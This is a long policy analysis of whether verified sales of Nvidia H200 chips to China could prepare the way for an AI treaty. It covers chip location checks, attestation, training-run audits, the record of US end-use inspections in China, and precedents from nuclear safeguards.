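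A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one could be caused by either distance or a busy network. Several landmarks locate the chip more precisely than one, since it must lie inside all of their circles.

A chip can be located more precisely when a trusted server is nearby. Seoul is nearly 900 kilometres from Shanghai, so a chip in Shanghai would take at least 8 or 9 milliseconds to answer a server in Seoul. That response time would place the chip only within a circle that includes all of Korea and a large part of eastern China. To locate a licensed H200 in Shanghai more precisely, someone would have to run trusted servers inside China, with Beijing's permission. Negotiating that permission would be useful practice for a treaty, perhaps more useful than the location readings.

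Location checks also work only on chips that are installed and connected, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong could not have answered one.

The technology is close to ready. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, which is from the same generation as the H200, and that Nvidia is developing its own version, initially for Blackwell chips. Ansari estimates that a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Even Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is about half a percent of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

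CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, stresses how little such a check would reveal. The software could not access models, data or computations. The chip companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. These assurances make the check easier for customers to accept but less useful for a treaty. Inspectors would need to know what the chips compute, and China could not let an American company decide which findings to pass on.

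### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, protected circuitry checks that the chip's firmware, the lowest layer of its software, carries the manufacturer's signature. The chip signs its reports with the key, and a verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The key and the protected circuitry are the chip's root of trust. If someone compromises them, the verifier can't rely on any of the chip's reports.

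Sellers can forge serial-number labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the labels as a quick screen and then confirming the result with attestation from a powered-on chip.

But a valid report does not show what the chip is computing, because the same firmware can run a weather forecast or a banned training run. Verifying the work itself requires a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor where even the machine's owner cannot read or change the running code. A developer could then prove that it had run an agreed safety test, or kept a training run below a limit, without showing anyone the model.

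Ansari thinks this use still needs research and development. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips, but according to his source, Nvidia's sealed environments could not cover work spread over several chips. Nvidia had suggested it would add this ability in its next generation, so newer chips may already have it.

Physical security is a more lasting problem. Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where strangers share machines. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A state that wanted to break a treaty would have the chips in its own buildings.

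### How inspectors could check a training run

In one approach, the operator of a data centre logs every job on every chip, and inspectors check the log by other means. They then add up the unexplained chip-hours. If there are too few for a banned training run, the site passes. The amount of computation is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve, times the seconds they run. Avellar and Grunewald propose the same calculation for auditing cloud companies.

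The logs would have to be nearly complete. A site with 10,000 H200s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 28 of the 2,160 hours in a quarter, so inspectors would have to account for almost 99 percent of its chip-hours to rule out a banned run. Idle time and crashed jobs could easily take up the last percent. At a site with 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to account for only 87 percent. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations would make the task much easier, because even 10,000 chips could not finish such a run in one quarter. Inspectors would still have to combine the figures from different quarters and sites.

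Inspectors can test the logs by repeating some of the work. During training, a developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. If the developer has lied about the work, the two should not match. Ansari traces the idea to Jia and colleagues, and describes a version by Yonadav Shavit in which the chip's firmware saves the weights and sends a short digital fingerprint of each copy to a server the inspectors trust.

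Inspectors can detect false intervals by repeating a small sample. If 5 percent of the intervals are false and an inspector repeats 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. However, this tests only the jobs that the operator has declared. An undeclared run leaves no saved copies to compare, so inspectors would still need to account for the hours not covered by declared jobs.

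They would also need somewhere secure to do the work. A developer's code, data and weights are among its most valuable secrets, and for a government they may be military secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak this information, but calls this "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it, would avoid the problem, but Shavit found them too inefficient for training on this scale.

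Inspectors could also try to recognise training from the outside. Ansari reports that software using measurements such as power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that rate, it would still misjudge about 50 jobs in every 1,000. The test also took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically studied how well such software works when an operator tries to mislead it.

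Another option is to make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions with a finished model exchange little. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would require only minor changes to existing technology. The approach suits two governments that distrust each other well, because inspectors can check the connections without seeing any code.

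Progress in training methods is weakening the idea, though. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but a treaty would have to revise its limits on connections as the methods improve.

### How ready the mechanisms are

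Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some are deployable now, and some are near-term, which need engineering but no basic research. Others need research and development (R&D) because they have no working prototype, and a few are speculative. He based these ratings on his own judgement of published work and did not test any hardware. The last column of the table covers how far a government could rely on each mechanism if its rival owned the chips.

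| Mechanism | Readiness | What the silicon needs | Could a rival trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Now | Nothing | Yes, at sites that inspectors can enter |
| Power monitoring | Now, for rough detection | Nothing | Partly: it shows activity but not purpose |
| Chip registry | Near-term | A unique identity | Only with checks on the actual chips |
| Location by signal timing | Near-term | A protected key, which the H100 has | Only with trusted landmarks and a secure key |
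| Remote attestation | Near-term commercially; R&D for treaty use | A root of trust, which the H100 has | Not with today's physical security |
| Attested workloads | R&D | A sealed environment that covers whole clusters | Not yet |
| Re-running declared training | R&D | Secure firmware, if the chip keeps the records | Yes, if both sides trust the place of testing |
| Counting operations on the chip | R&D | Tamper-resistant counters | Not yet |
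| FlexHEG | R&D | A security processor in a sealed enclosure | Possibly, if both sides accept the design |
| Joint approval of training runs by cryptographic key | Speculative | Circuitry that checks approvals | Unknown: no prototype exists |

The methods that can be deployed now need no special hardware in the chip, but those that could show what a chip computes without an inspector nearby need hardware that chips now on sale lack.

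Space on the chip is not the main obstacle. One design for counting and limiting operations would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once engineers add protection against attack. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and he considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

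Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. The draft agreement's commentary is somewhat more optimistic, partly on the expectation that engineers could add checks to chips already installed. On either schedule, the mechanisms that a limit on training would need most won't be ready in 2026, so selling H200s that year gives nobody practice with them.

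Ansari's scheme offers some support for the opposite view. He thinks location tracking and remote attestation suit agreements between two states, such as the United States and China, while counting operations, re-running training and flexHEGs belong to a later treaty with an international inspectorate. If he is right, export checks could be practice for a first, modest deal.

But his main example of the two-state arrangement is the current US export-control regime, which China never agreed to. How much a first deal could use export checks depends on what the deal limits. Location checks would help with an agreement to keep large clusters at declared sites. An agreement to limit training would need much more than location checks, even with only two members.

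### Whether a rival could believe the result

The security features that chips already have were designed for commercial customers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that such designs would often not be secure enough for high-stakes international verification, or would lack the right features. Chipmakers plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. They also compromise on security testing to get new products to market quickly, and their customers are poorly placed to judge how secure the chips are.

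Manufacturers also tend to build security features tightly into their proprietary systems, so governments could not easily require other companies to copy them. This would be a serious problem for a treaty with China, because the treaty would have to cover Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's.

Chinese officials might not trust reports from an American chip even if the chip were secure. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, which would give those officials good reason to be wary. Outside experts can review code line by line, but their methods for judging a chip's physical defences are less established. A design that both sides had reviewed or built together would be easier to trust.

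Ansari argues that treaty hardware need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. A state laboratory might defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. He worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run.

This makes oversight of production important. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors thoroughly test about one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and other safeguards would add to that. No joint body oversaw the production of the H200s that China has bought, and a later agreement can't change that, though a separate security device might partly make up for the missing oversight.

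### What carries over to the draft treaty

The table pairs each main requirement of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with the closest export check from Avellar and Grunewald's three classes.

| Treaty requirement | Closest export check | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Register all large clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days | Location: chip registry, site inspections | Much, but only for chips under American controls |
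| Give 14 days' notice before moving chips | Location: shipping records, signal timing | Some: these can reveal a move afterwards |
| Prevent small clusters from combining | User: ownership checks | Some: they can link sites with the same owner |
| Monitor continuously what chips are doing | Use: audits of compute supplied to customers | Little: they give totals but not the kind of work |
| Approve medium-sized training runs in advance | Use: declared purpose against line of business | Almost nothing |
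| Switch off chips that nobody can verify | None | Nothing |
| Track production at every AI chip factory | None | Nothing for Chinese factories |

Export checks would help most with the register, but even there the existing records are limited. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, while an inspector needs to know how many are at a site today. American rules require current inventories only from data centres in a special approval programme. BIS could extend that duty to buyers of licensed H200s, which would bring its records much closer to what the draft requires.

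The compute audits could also be extended to help verify a treaty. A cloud company that reports how many operations each customer has used already has half of the information treaty inspectors would want. The other half is how much of that work was training. Such audits also have an immediate use, because BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access depends on how much computing power a data centre makes available to Chinese companies.

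None of this would help find chips that a government has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the technical side of enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think the first two remain feasible even if a violation needs only a small amount of compute. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

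Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft agreement would require governments to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. To find the clusters in between, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and the local police. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors, whose early work concentrated on declared facilities, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

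Licensed sales would make this search only slightly easier. A chip with a recorded serial number and buyer can join the hidden stock only if someone moves it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which attributed about 1.12 million advanced AI chips to China without tracing them to particular companies. If 50,000 H200s reached the mainland in 2026, they would equal less than 5 percent of that total.

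A visit to the data centre is the export check closest to what a treaty would use first. The draft agreement would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips because, according to its commentary, chip security is currently too weak for remote monitoring. Scher and Thiergart likewise think physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. An export inspector counts chips, checks serial numbers and leaves, whereas a treaty inspector would stay to monitor power use, network connections and the jobs the chips run. Even the shorter export visit would need Beijing to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and the January rule does not require such a visit.

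## Do inspections attached to a sale become lasting habits and institutions?

American officials have inspected exported goods inside China, with interruptions, since 1998. These inspections are the closest existing practice to the checks that might accompany a chip sale, so they are a fair test of whether such checks would create lasting habits or institutions that could be used for a treaty.

If inspections created lasting habits and institutions, we would see a register of chips and data centres, an office on each side that the other can contact, agreed procedures for visits, accredited auditors, a channel for reporting incidents, and engineers in both countries who have run the checks. The inspections in China have produced contact offices and visit procedures. But Chinese cooperation has mostly depended on what Beijing stood to gain or lose in trade, which suggests that it is unlikely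 to become a habit.

### How an end-use check in China works

In an end-use check, the exporting government confirms who holds an item and what they use it for. BIS conducts two kinds, according to Commerce OIG (2026), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. Pre-licence checks examine a buyer before BIS approves the sale, and post-shipment verifications examine goods that have arrived. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes post-shipment verifications in *Export Controls* (2008). An agent must inspect the goods or the records of what happened to them, confirm that they are at the stated site and serve the stated purpose, and note any evasive answers.

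The checks in China began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. The Commerce Department announced the 100th while Norman Mineta was commerce secretary, between July 2000 and January 2001, so the early pace was about 40 to 50 a year. That was a small number compared with the volume of trade. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) counted 26,340 licences for goods with both civilian and military uses in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. About 7,400 were for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia, and Commerce had checked few of those after shipment.

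Until 2004, Beijing limited how many visits American officials could make and what they could look at. In April of that year, the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) agreed on an End-Use Visit Understanding. It set procedures for visits and a way to consult about problems, according to *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an American summary of that month's trade talks. The summary adds that settling the issue would "allow for increased U.S. exports to China of high-technology items".

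The Chinese importer first obtains an End-User Statement from MOFCOM. In 2008, this was required for certain licensed goods worth more than $50,000, and the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still lists the requirement. American officials then ask MOFCOM to schedule the visit. According to a leaked cable from U.S. Embassy Beijing (2007), the offices involved were a division of MOFCOM's department for machinery, electronics and high technology and the embassy's export control attaché. The two countries had also set up a working group on high-technology trade, which BIS (2006) described as building on the understanding.

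By 2007, trade in controlled goods had produced named offices, a written procedure and a forum for complaints. These institutions are modest, but a treaty would need all three.

MOFCOM's role also lets it veto inspections. In October 2007, it announced that Chinese organisations could not host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. If Alibaba promised in a licence application to admit American inspectors to its data centres, it would need MOFCOM's permission to keep the promise.

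A licence condition requiring an inspection is also poor evidence that the inspection took place. GAO found that Commerce approved 1,466 licences for semiconductor equipment and materials for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, of which 903 (62 percent) required a post-shipment check. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks Commerce had carried out. GAO reported only that such checks "remain limited", even after the 2004 understanding.

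### Did China cooperate from habit or to keep its supplies?

The visits stopped about 16 years after the understanding was reached. Kevin Kurland, a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate in January 2024 that before the policy changed in October 2022, the Chinese government "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

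On 7 October 2022, the day it announced the first big controls on AI chips, BIS changed its policy so that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List because its government kept failing to arrange a check, even if the company itself had done nothing wrong (BIS, 2022). Supplying a company on that list requires a licence, which BIS often refuses. BIS already kept a milder Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it had been unable to confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply these companies, and must get a signed statement from them even for goods that need no licence.

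Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out the timetable for the threat. If a government has not arranged a check within 60 days of the request, the company goes on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving it to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on 7 October and ended on 6 December. BIS also added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on 7 October, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Chemistry.

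Visits resumed almost at once. On 15 December, BIS announced that it was removing 25 Chinese parties from its restricted lists after successful checks in cooperation with the Chinese government (BIS, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). It removed another 27 in August 2023. Kurland counted more than 130 completed checks in China in the year after the announcement, about three times the initial yearly pace.

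BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), which announced the August removals, says the policy "led directly to the scheduling of end-use checks" in China. BIS has an obvious interest in crediting its own policy, and the end of China's Covid lockdowns is another possible explanation. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS, praised China's cooperation in September 2024 and said it had improved since the lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

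Covid may well explain why the visits stopped, but not when they resumed. China began lifting most of its Covid restrictions only on 7 December 2022. By then, with the deadline approaching, American officials must already have made most of the visits that led to the December removals.

The Russian case supports the same conclusion. BIS applied the same policy to Russia, but no checks took place, and it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December 2022. Russia was already under sweeping American export controls because of its invasion of Ukraine, so its companies had little left to lose. China's government arranged the visits while its companies still had a great deal to lose.

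The older arrangements were still useful. MOFCOM and the embassy went from no checks to more than 130 in a year without first negotiating a new agreement, probably because both already knew whom to call and what a visit involved. The threat gave Beijing a reason to cooperate, and the 2004 understanding let it do so quickly. A treaty could likewise benefit from an arrangement that had been idle for years.

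Progress was uneven after that. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing a week after the August removals. She set out what Washington expected from end-use checks, refused Chinese requests to loosen technology controls, and agreed to a working group on export control enforcement (Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023)). In December 2023 BIS took four more Chinese companies off the Unverified List, including Ningbo III Lasers, which had been listed since October 2022. A few days later BIS added 13 other Chinese companies that it had been unable to verify (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Unverified List* (2023)).

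A partial test of habit came in late 2025, when the United States eased the threat as part of a trade truce. BIS postponed until November 2026 a rule that would have extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reported in July 2026 that BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eight months.

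David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long blocking of checks, according to Lokmat Times. This is weak evidence of habit, since the delays might have been expected to return if China had cooperated only because of the list. But the freeze was then only about three months old, Peters gave no count of completed checks in the reported exchange, and Beijing had its own reasons not to disturb the truce.

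On balance, the fear of losing supplies explains the record since 2022 better than habit does. The threat worked because the Entity List covers a wide range of American goods, and the 31 organisations listed in October 2022 included a machinery company and a maker of biological products. This weakens the argument for selling chips, because Washington had this leverage without selling any advanced AI chips. A threat to withhold H200s in particular would have had little force in 2026, when Beijing was itself holding them back at the border.

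The procedure is also much too slow for an AI treaty. A government can let 120 days pass before BIS begins to move a company to the Entity List. In that time, the owner of 10,000 H200s could move the chips or complete about 100 training runs of 10²⁴ operations each, the draft treaty's limit for a single run.

### The validated end-user programme

The validated end-user (VEU) programme came closer to a standing inspection arrangement. BIS vets a company once, and suppliers can then ship approved goods to its approved sites without a licence for each shipment. In return, the company certifies that it will use the goods only for civilian purposes, keeps records, and accepts reviews by American officials at its plants. BIS launched the programme for China in June 2007 and approved five companies that October. Three of them, including the chipmaker SMIC, could receive semiconductor equipment or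 materials.

But BIS and Beijing had not agreed on how the reviews would work. MOFCOM issued its notice about foreign investigations in the same month as the first approvals, and asked BIS to approve no more companies until they had agreed on terms. As a stopgap, BIS asked the five companies to obtain End-User Statements so that it could visit them under the 2004 understanding. The programme was supposed to reduce paperwork, but some suppliers now found it easier to keep using ordinary licences.

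By June 2008, only one of the three semiconductor companies had received anything through the programme, which accounted for about 6 percent of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China. BIS's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the reviews. GAO recommended suspending the programme until there was an agreement.

That December, The Washington Times (2008) reported that BIS had drafted a regulation to do so. According to Export Law Blog, the article quoted an official who said the programme would "either be fixed or ended before Jan. 20", the day President Bush left office, and who thought Beijing was unlikely to give way. BIS disputed the article, saying it had been able to make site checks in China and was only trying to formalise the procedures.

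China and the United States reached an agreement in January 2009, and on the 13th the Commerce Department announced that the programme was fully operational. Commerce officials told GAO that they then began the on-site reviews.

This case is the best evidence in the record for selling first. Easier supply gave Washington and Beijing a reason to negotiate inspections at Chinese chip plants, and they agreed on terms after 19 months. But it supports the theory only in part, because the programme barely worked until the two governments reached their agreement. The agreement's text is classified, so other countries could not adopt its procedures unless the two governments chose to share them.

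The arrangement also proved insecure. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw validated status from the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory-chip makers, at the end of that year. In November 2026, BIS abolished a separate version of the status for data centres in its rule on remote access, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. Avellar and Grunewald had pointed to that version as a model because its holders had to keep inventories of their chips and report to BIS twice a year.

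The US government made both decisions on its own. A company that opens its plant to inspectors in return for easier supply can therefore lose that benefit when US policy changes. Its managers and MOFCOM may then be less willing to make the same bargain again.

### Who would carry out the inspections?

At the February 2026 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said BIS had "only 11 export control officers conducting end-use checks overseas", and only some of them can be in China. BIS made more than 1,100 checks in over 50 countries in 2022 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023)). To match that, 11 officers would each have to make about 100 checks a year, although other federal officials sometimes make checks on BIS's behalf.

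The administration has requested more money for BIS, but much of it would pay for staff in the United States. Its $303 million request for fiscal year 2026 was to fund nearly 200 enforcement agents there and more officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). For 2027 it requested $450 million, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave BIS short of resources.

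This shortage may not matter much for the chips that have reached China. If the tens of thousands of H200s on the mainland are in ten data centres, visiting each centre every three months would take 40 checks a year, well under the 130 that officials carried out after October 2022. BIS could do this with its current staff if MOFCOM allowed it.

Treaty inspection would take far more people. Epoch AI attributes roughly 1.12 million advanced chips to China without naming an owner. If these were spread across 112 sites of 10,000 chips each, keeping one inspector on duty at every site around the clock would take about 470 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays. That is more than 40 times the number of officers BIS has worldwide.

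Avellar and Grunewald propose using private auditors so that inspections can expand without hiring as many officials. Before a visit, the company would send its licence, inventory and floor plan. At the site, the auditor would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, test that the machines work, and photograph them, recording the time and place. The results would go into a BIS database.

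Auditors would also have to verify the identity of the people they meet. In the alleged smuggling scheme involving people from Super Micro, one defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

The main legal difficulty in China would be sending the results to BIS. MOFCOM's 2007 notice applies to foreign governments, but an auditor accredited by BIS and reporting to it would look very much like an agent of one. China's 2021 Data Security Law also forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. A chip inventory sent to an agency that investigates export crimes would probably need that approval. Secrecy law could completely bar inspections at any site that works for the government or the military.

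Video inspections would have the same problem, because they would show the inside of a Chinese data centre to someone reporting to the US government. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having staff carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor tells them where to point it and which rack to open. The unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute AI-generated footage.

A Chinese auditor would have less trouble with Chinese law than a foreign one, but would find it harder to gain American trust. In October 2022, BIS listed 31 organisations because it had been unable to confirm that they were legitimate. Four of them had testing or metrology in their names, such as CCIC Southern Electronic Product Testing, and companies like these might have the skills for the work.

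Chinese objections to inspections go beyond what the law says. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft American rule, since withdrawn, on chips for data centres in other countries. It describes the required disclosures as largely "one-way transparency" and argues that sending American officials to inspect servers and read operating logs would challenge the host country's sovereignty and data security. If scholars in Shanghai object to such visits in Europe and Southeast Asia, Beijing is unlikely to find them more acceptable in China. It might more readily accept an auditor who reported only a pass or fail, but both governments would first have to agree on the auditor.

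### Which institutions could a chip licence create?

BIS can write almost any duty into a licence, and a buyer who wants the chips may accept it. But a licence binds only the exporter and the buyer, which limits the institutions it can set up.

| Institution | What a licence could create | What needs an agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|
| Register | A list of the licensed chips, with serial numbers, owners and sites | Entries for Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and American data centres |
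| Contact offices | Little, since both governments have them for trade | A mandate to deal with AI development |
| Visit procedures | A buyer's promise to admit inspectors | MOFCOM's permission, and visits at short notice |
| Accredited auditors | Paid work for them | Recognition in Beijing, and the right to report abroad |
| Incident reporting | Reports from the buyer when chips fail, move or go missing | Reports from each government to the other |
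| Trained engineers | Staff at the seller and the buyer who have run the checks together | Training for government inspectors on both sides |

The register would be the easiest to start, since BIS could ask H200 buyers for the same records that the abolished data-centre programme required, and no site visits would be needed. Beijing might still object to the data leaving the country.

A sale could add most to what already exists by training engineers. In a customs-style visit, officials learn to match labels with paperwork. By running location checks and remote attestation on thousands of chips for a year, engineers at Nvidia and Alibaba would learn how often compliant chips fail to respond, what a false alarm looks like, and how long a repair takes. Treaty inspectors would need to know this before they accused anyone of cheating. Alibaba's engineers could later apply this knowledge to Chinese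 chips, but only if their government wanted them to.

Visits, auditors and mutual reporting all depend on MOFCOM or a higher authority in Beijing. A sale could still give the two governments an occasion to negotiate about them, as the validated end-user programme did. In that case, BIS allowed shipments first, in 2007, and waited 19 months for the terms of the visits. This suggests negotiating visits before shipping AI chips, because 19 months is a large part of a chip's working life.

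## Did earlier sales under safeguards prepare the way for treaties?

Nuclear suppliers also sold before settling many of the inspection rules, and in their case a treaty followed. From the mid-1950s, the United States supplied reactors and fuel to other countries on condition that American officials could inspect them. The treaty was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. By the late 1970s, international inspectors were monitoring it with methods that had grown partly out of the earlier supply contracts.

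Nuclear sales under safeguards are the best precedent for selling verified chips to prepare for a treaty. But the countries under inspection were mostly customers and allies, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States and the Soviet Union to accept inspections. Sales of supercomputers under similar conditions seem to have led to no treaty at all.

### How American inspections became international

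In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments give nuclear material to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for peaceful use. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. Nuclear trade had already begun by then. According to an IAEA chronology, the United States changed its law in 1954 to allow peaceful nuclear cooperation, and then made agreements with individual governments.

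The IAEA's founding Statute let the agency take over the checks on a sale if the buyer and seller asked, but the agency had no rules for carrying them out. Safeguards, the inspection and accounting rules for confirming that nobody has put supplied material to a forbidden use, were controversial from the start. India proposed in June 1958 that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). The Soviet Union supported the proposal, which was defeated by 17 votes to 6. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and later worked at the agency.

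The United States weakened the IAEA too. In 1958 it agreed that EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, could inspect American supplies itself. The IAEA's first director general, the American Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower, but Eisenhower cared more about strengthening Western European institutions. IAEA inspectors stayed out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

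The first international checks came from a single delivery of uranium, which Canada had in effect donated for a Japanese research reactor. The two governments wanted IAEA safeguards on it, partly to break the deadlock on the agency's board. The board approved rules for that reactor in January 1959. Writing new rules for every delivery would have taken too long, so in January 1961 the board adopted a general system for reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts.

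Cautious rules for inspectors followed in June 1961, after 18 months of discussion. A government got at least a week's notice of a visit, could reject an individual inspector, and could choose the inspector's route into the country. A new system in 1965 covered reactors of any size. The board extended it in 1966 to plants that recover plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make new fuel.

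As the system grew, the United States began to insist that IAEA inspectors replace its own whenever it signed or amended a supply agreement, except with EURATOM. According to Fischer, every customer except Japan objected at first, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and worried that the IAEA would send people from hostile countries. But many agreements were due for amendment, and the customers still depended on American nuclear supplies, so they agreed.

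Japan was the first to transfer safeguards to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in September 1963, for two large reactors and 11 smaller installations. At a hearing in the mid-1960s, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear policy in Congress, heard that the United States and six other countries had amended their agreements the previous year to allow such transfers. The IAEA, the supplier and the customer then signed a three-way contract called a safeguards transfer agreement. The IAEA's *Information Circulars* include such contracts with Vietnam and with the Chinese government in Taipei.

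These transfers are the clearest evidence for the fifth premise of the treaty argument, that control of the checks could pass from the seller to a neutral body. The United States could insist on them because its customers needed what it sold. Beijing, by contrast, held back the H200s that Washington had licensed.

### What the NPT reused and what it needed afresh

In mid-1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 countries. By mid-1970, a few months after the NPT came into force, its agreements covered 82 installations in 32 countries. Its safeguards budget grew from $354,000 in 1965 to $1.27 million in 1970. The agency therefore already had inspectors, a budget and legal texts when the treaty gave it a much larger job.

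The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, required countries without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The agency's staff adapted the 1965 system into a model agreement, after trying out their ideas in talks with Finland. A committee in which 48 countries took part then agreed on a text of 116 paragraphs in about eight months, less than half the time the board had spent on the inspectors' rules a decade earlier. The treaty's deadlines helped, as did many of these governments' earlier experience with inspections. Fischer thinks the experience with the 1965 system did much to prepare the agency for the treaty.

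The accounting method was newer. Between 1967 and 1969, the agency hired experts to work out how to track nuclear material across a whole country. They divided plants into "material balance areas". In each area, an inspector takes the opening stock *B*, adds receipts *R*, subtracts shipments *S*, and compares the result with the measured closing stock *E*. The material unaccounted for is (*B* + *R* − *S*) − *E*. If this is much larger than the likely measurement error, someone may have removed material.

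In 1967, ten inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency practised their accounting at a plant in West Valley, New York, that recovered plutonium and uranium from used fuel. They followed ten tons of fuel through the plant and accounted for more than 99.7 percent of the material. This practice did not require any sale abroad. The United States had also offered the agency four of its own reactors in 1962 so that it could test its procedures.

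The same sum would work for chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, likewise proposes locating chips at one point in time and then making sure they stay monitored. Chips come in whole units, so inspectors should be able to count them more accurately than plutonium dissolved in acid. They would need that accuracy, because a small error could hide a lot of computing power. An error of 0.3 percent in Epoch AI's count of 1.12 million Chinese chips with no known owner would be about 3,400 chips. If those chips were as fast as H200s, they could reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in about three and a half days.

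The hardest points in the NPT system needed new negotiations. Supply contracts had covered what the supplier delivered and the material made with it, while the treaty also covered plants and fuel that a country had produced itself. The industrial countries accepted this wider coverage but won limits on access. On routine visits, inspectors would go only to agreed points in each plant and would check nuclear material but not equipment. Japan wanted the IAEA to check only how Japan's national control system operated, but the United States and the Soviet Union successfully insisted that inspectors also take their own measurements.

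EURATOM was even harder to persuade. Its members without nuclear weapons wanted EURATOM to apply the treaty's safeguards itself and the IAEA to make only spot checks. The two organisations signed a compromise in 1973, but it came into force only in 1977, seven years after the treaty did. Japan, which had demanded equal treatment, brought its own agreement into force later that year.

The self-inspection that Washington granted in 1958 had apparently become the Europeans' starting position. Lenient terms in an AI chip sale could have the same effect. If Chinese companies spend years using H200s that nobody outside China checks, Beijing may regard any later inspection as a new demand.

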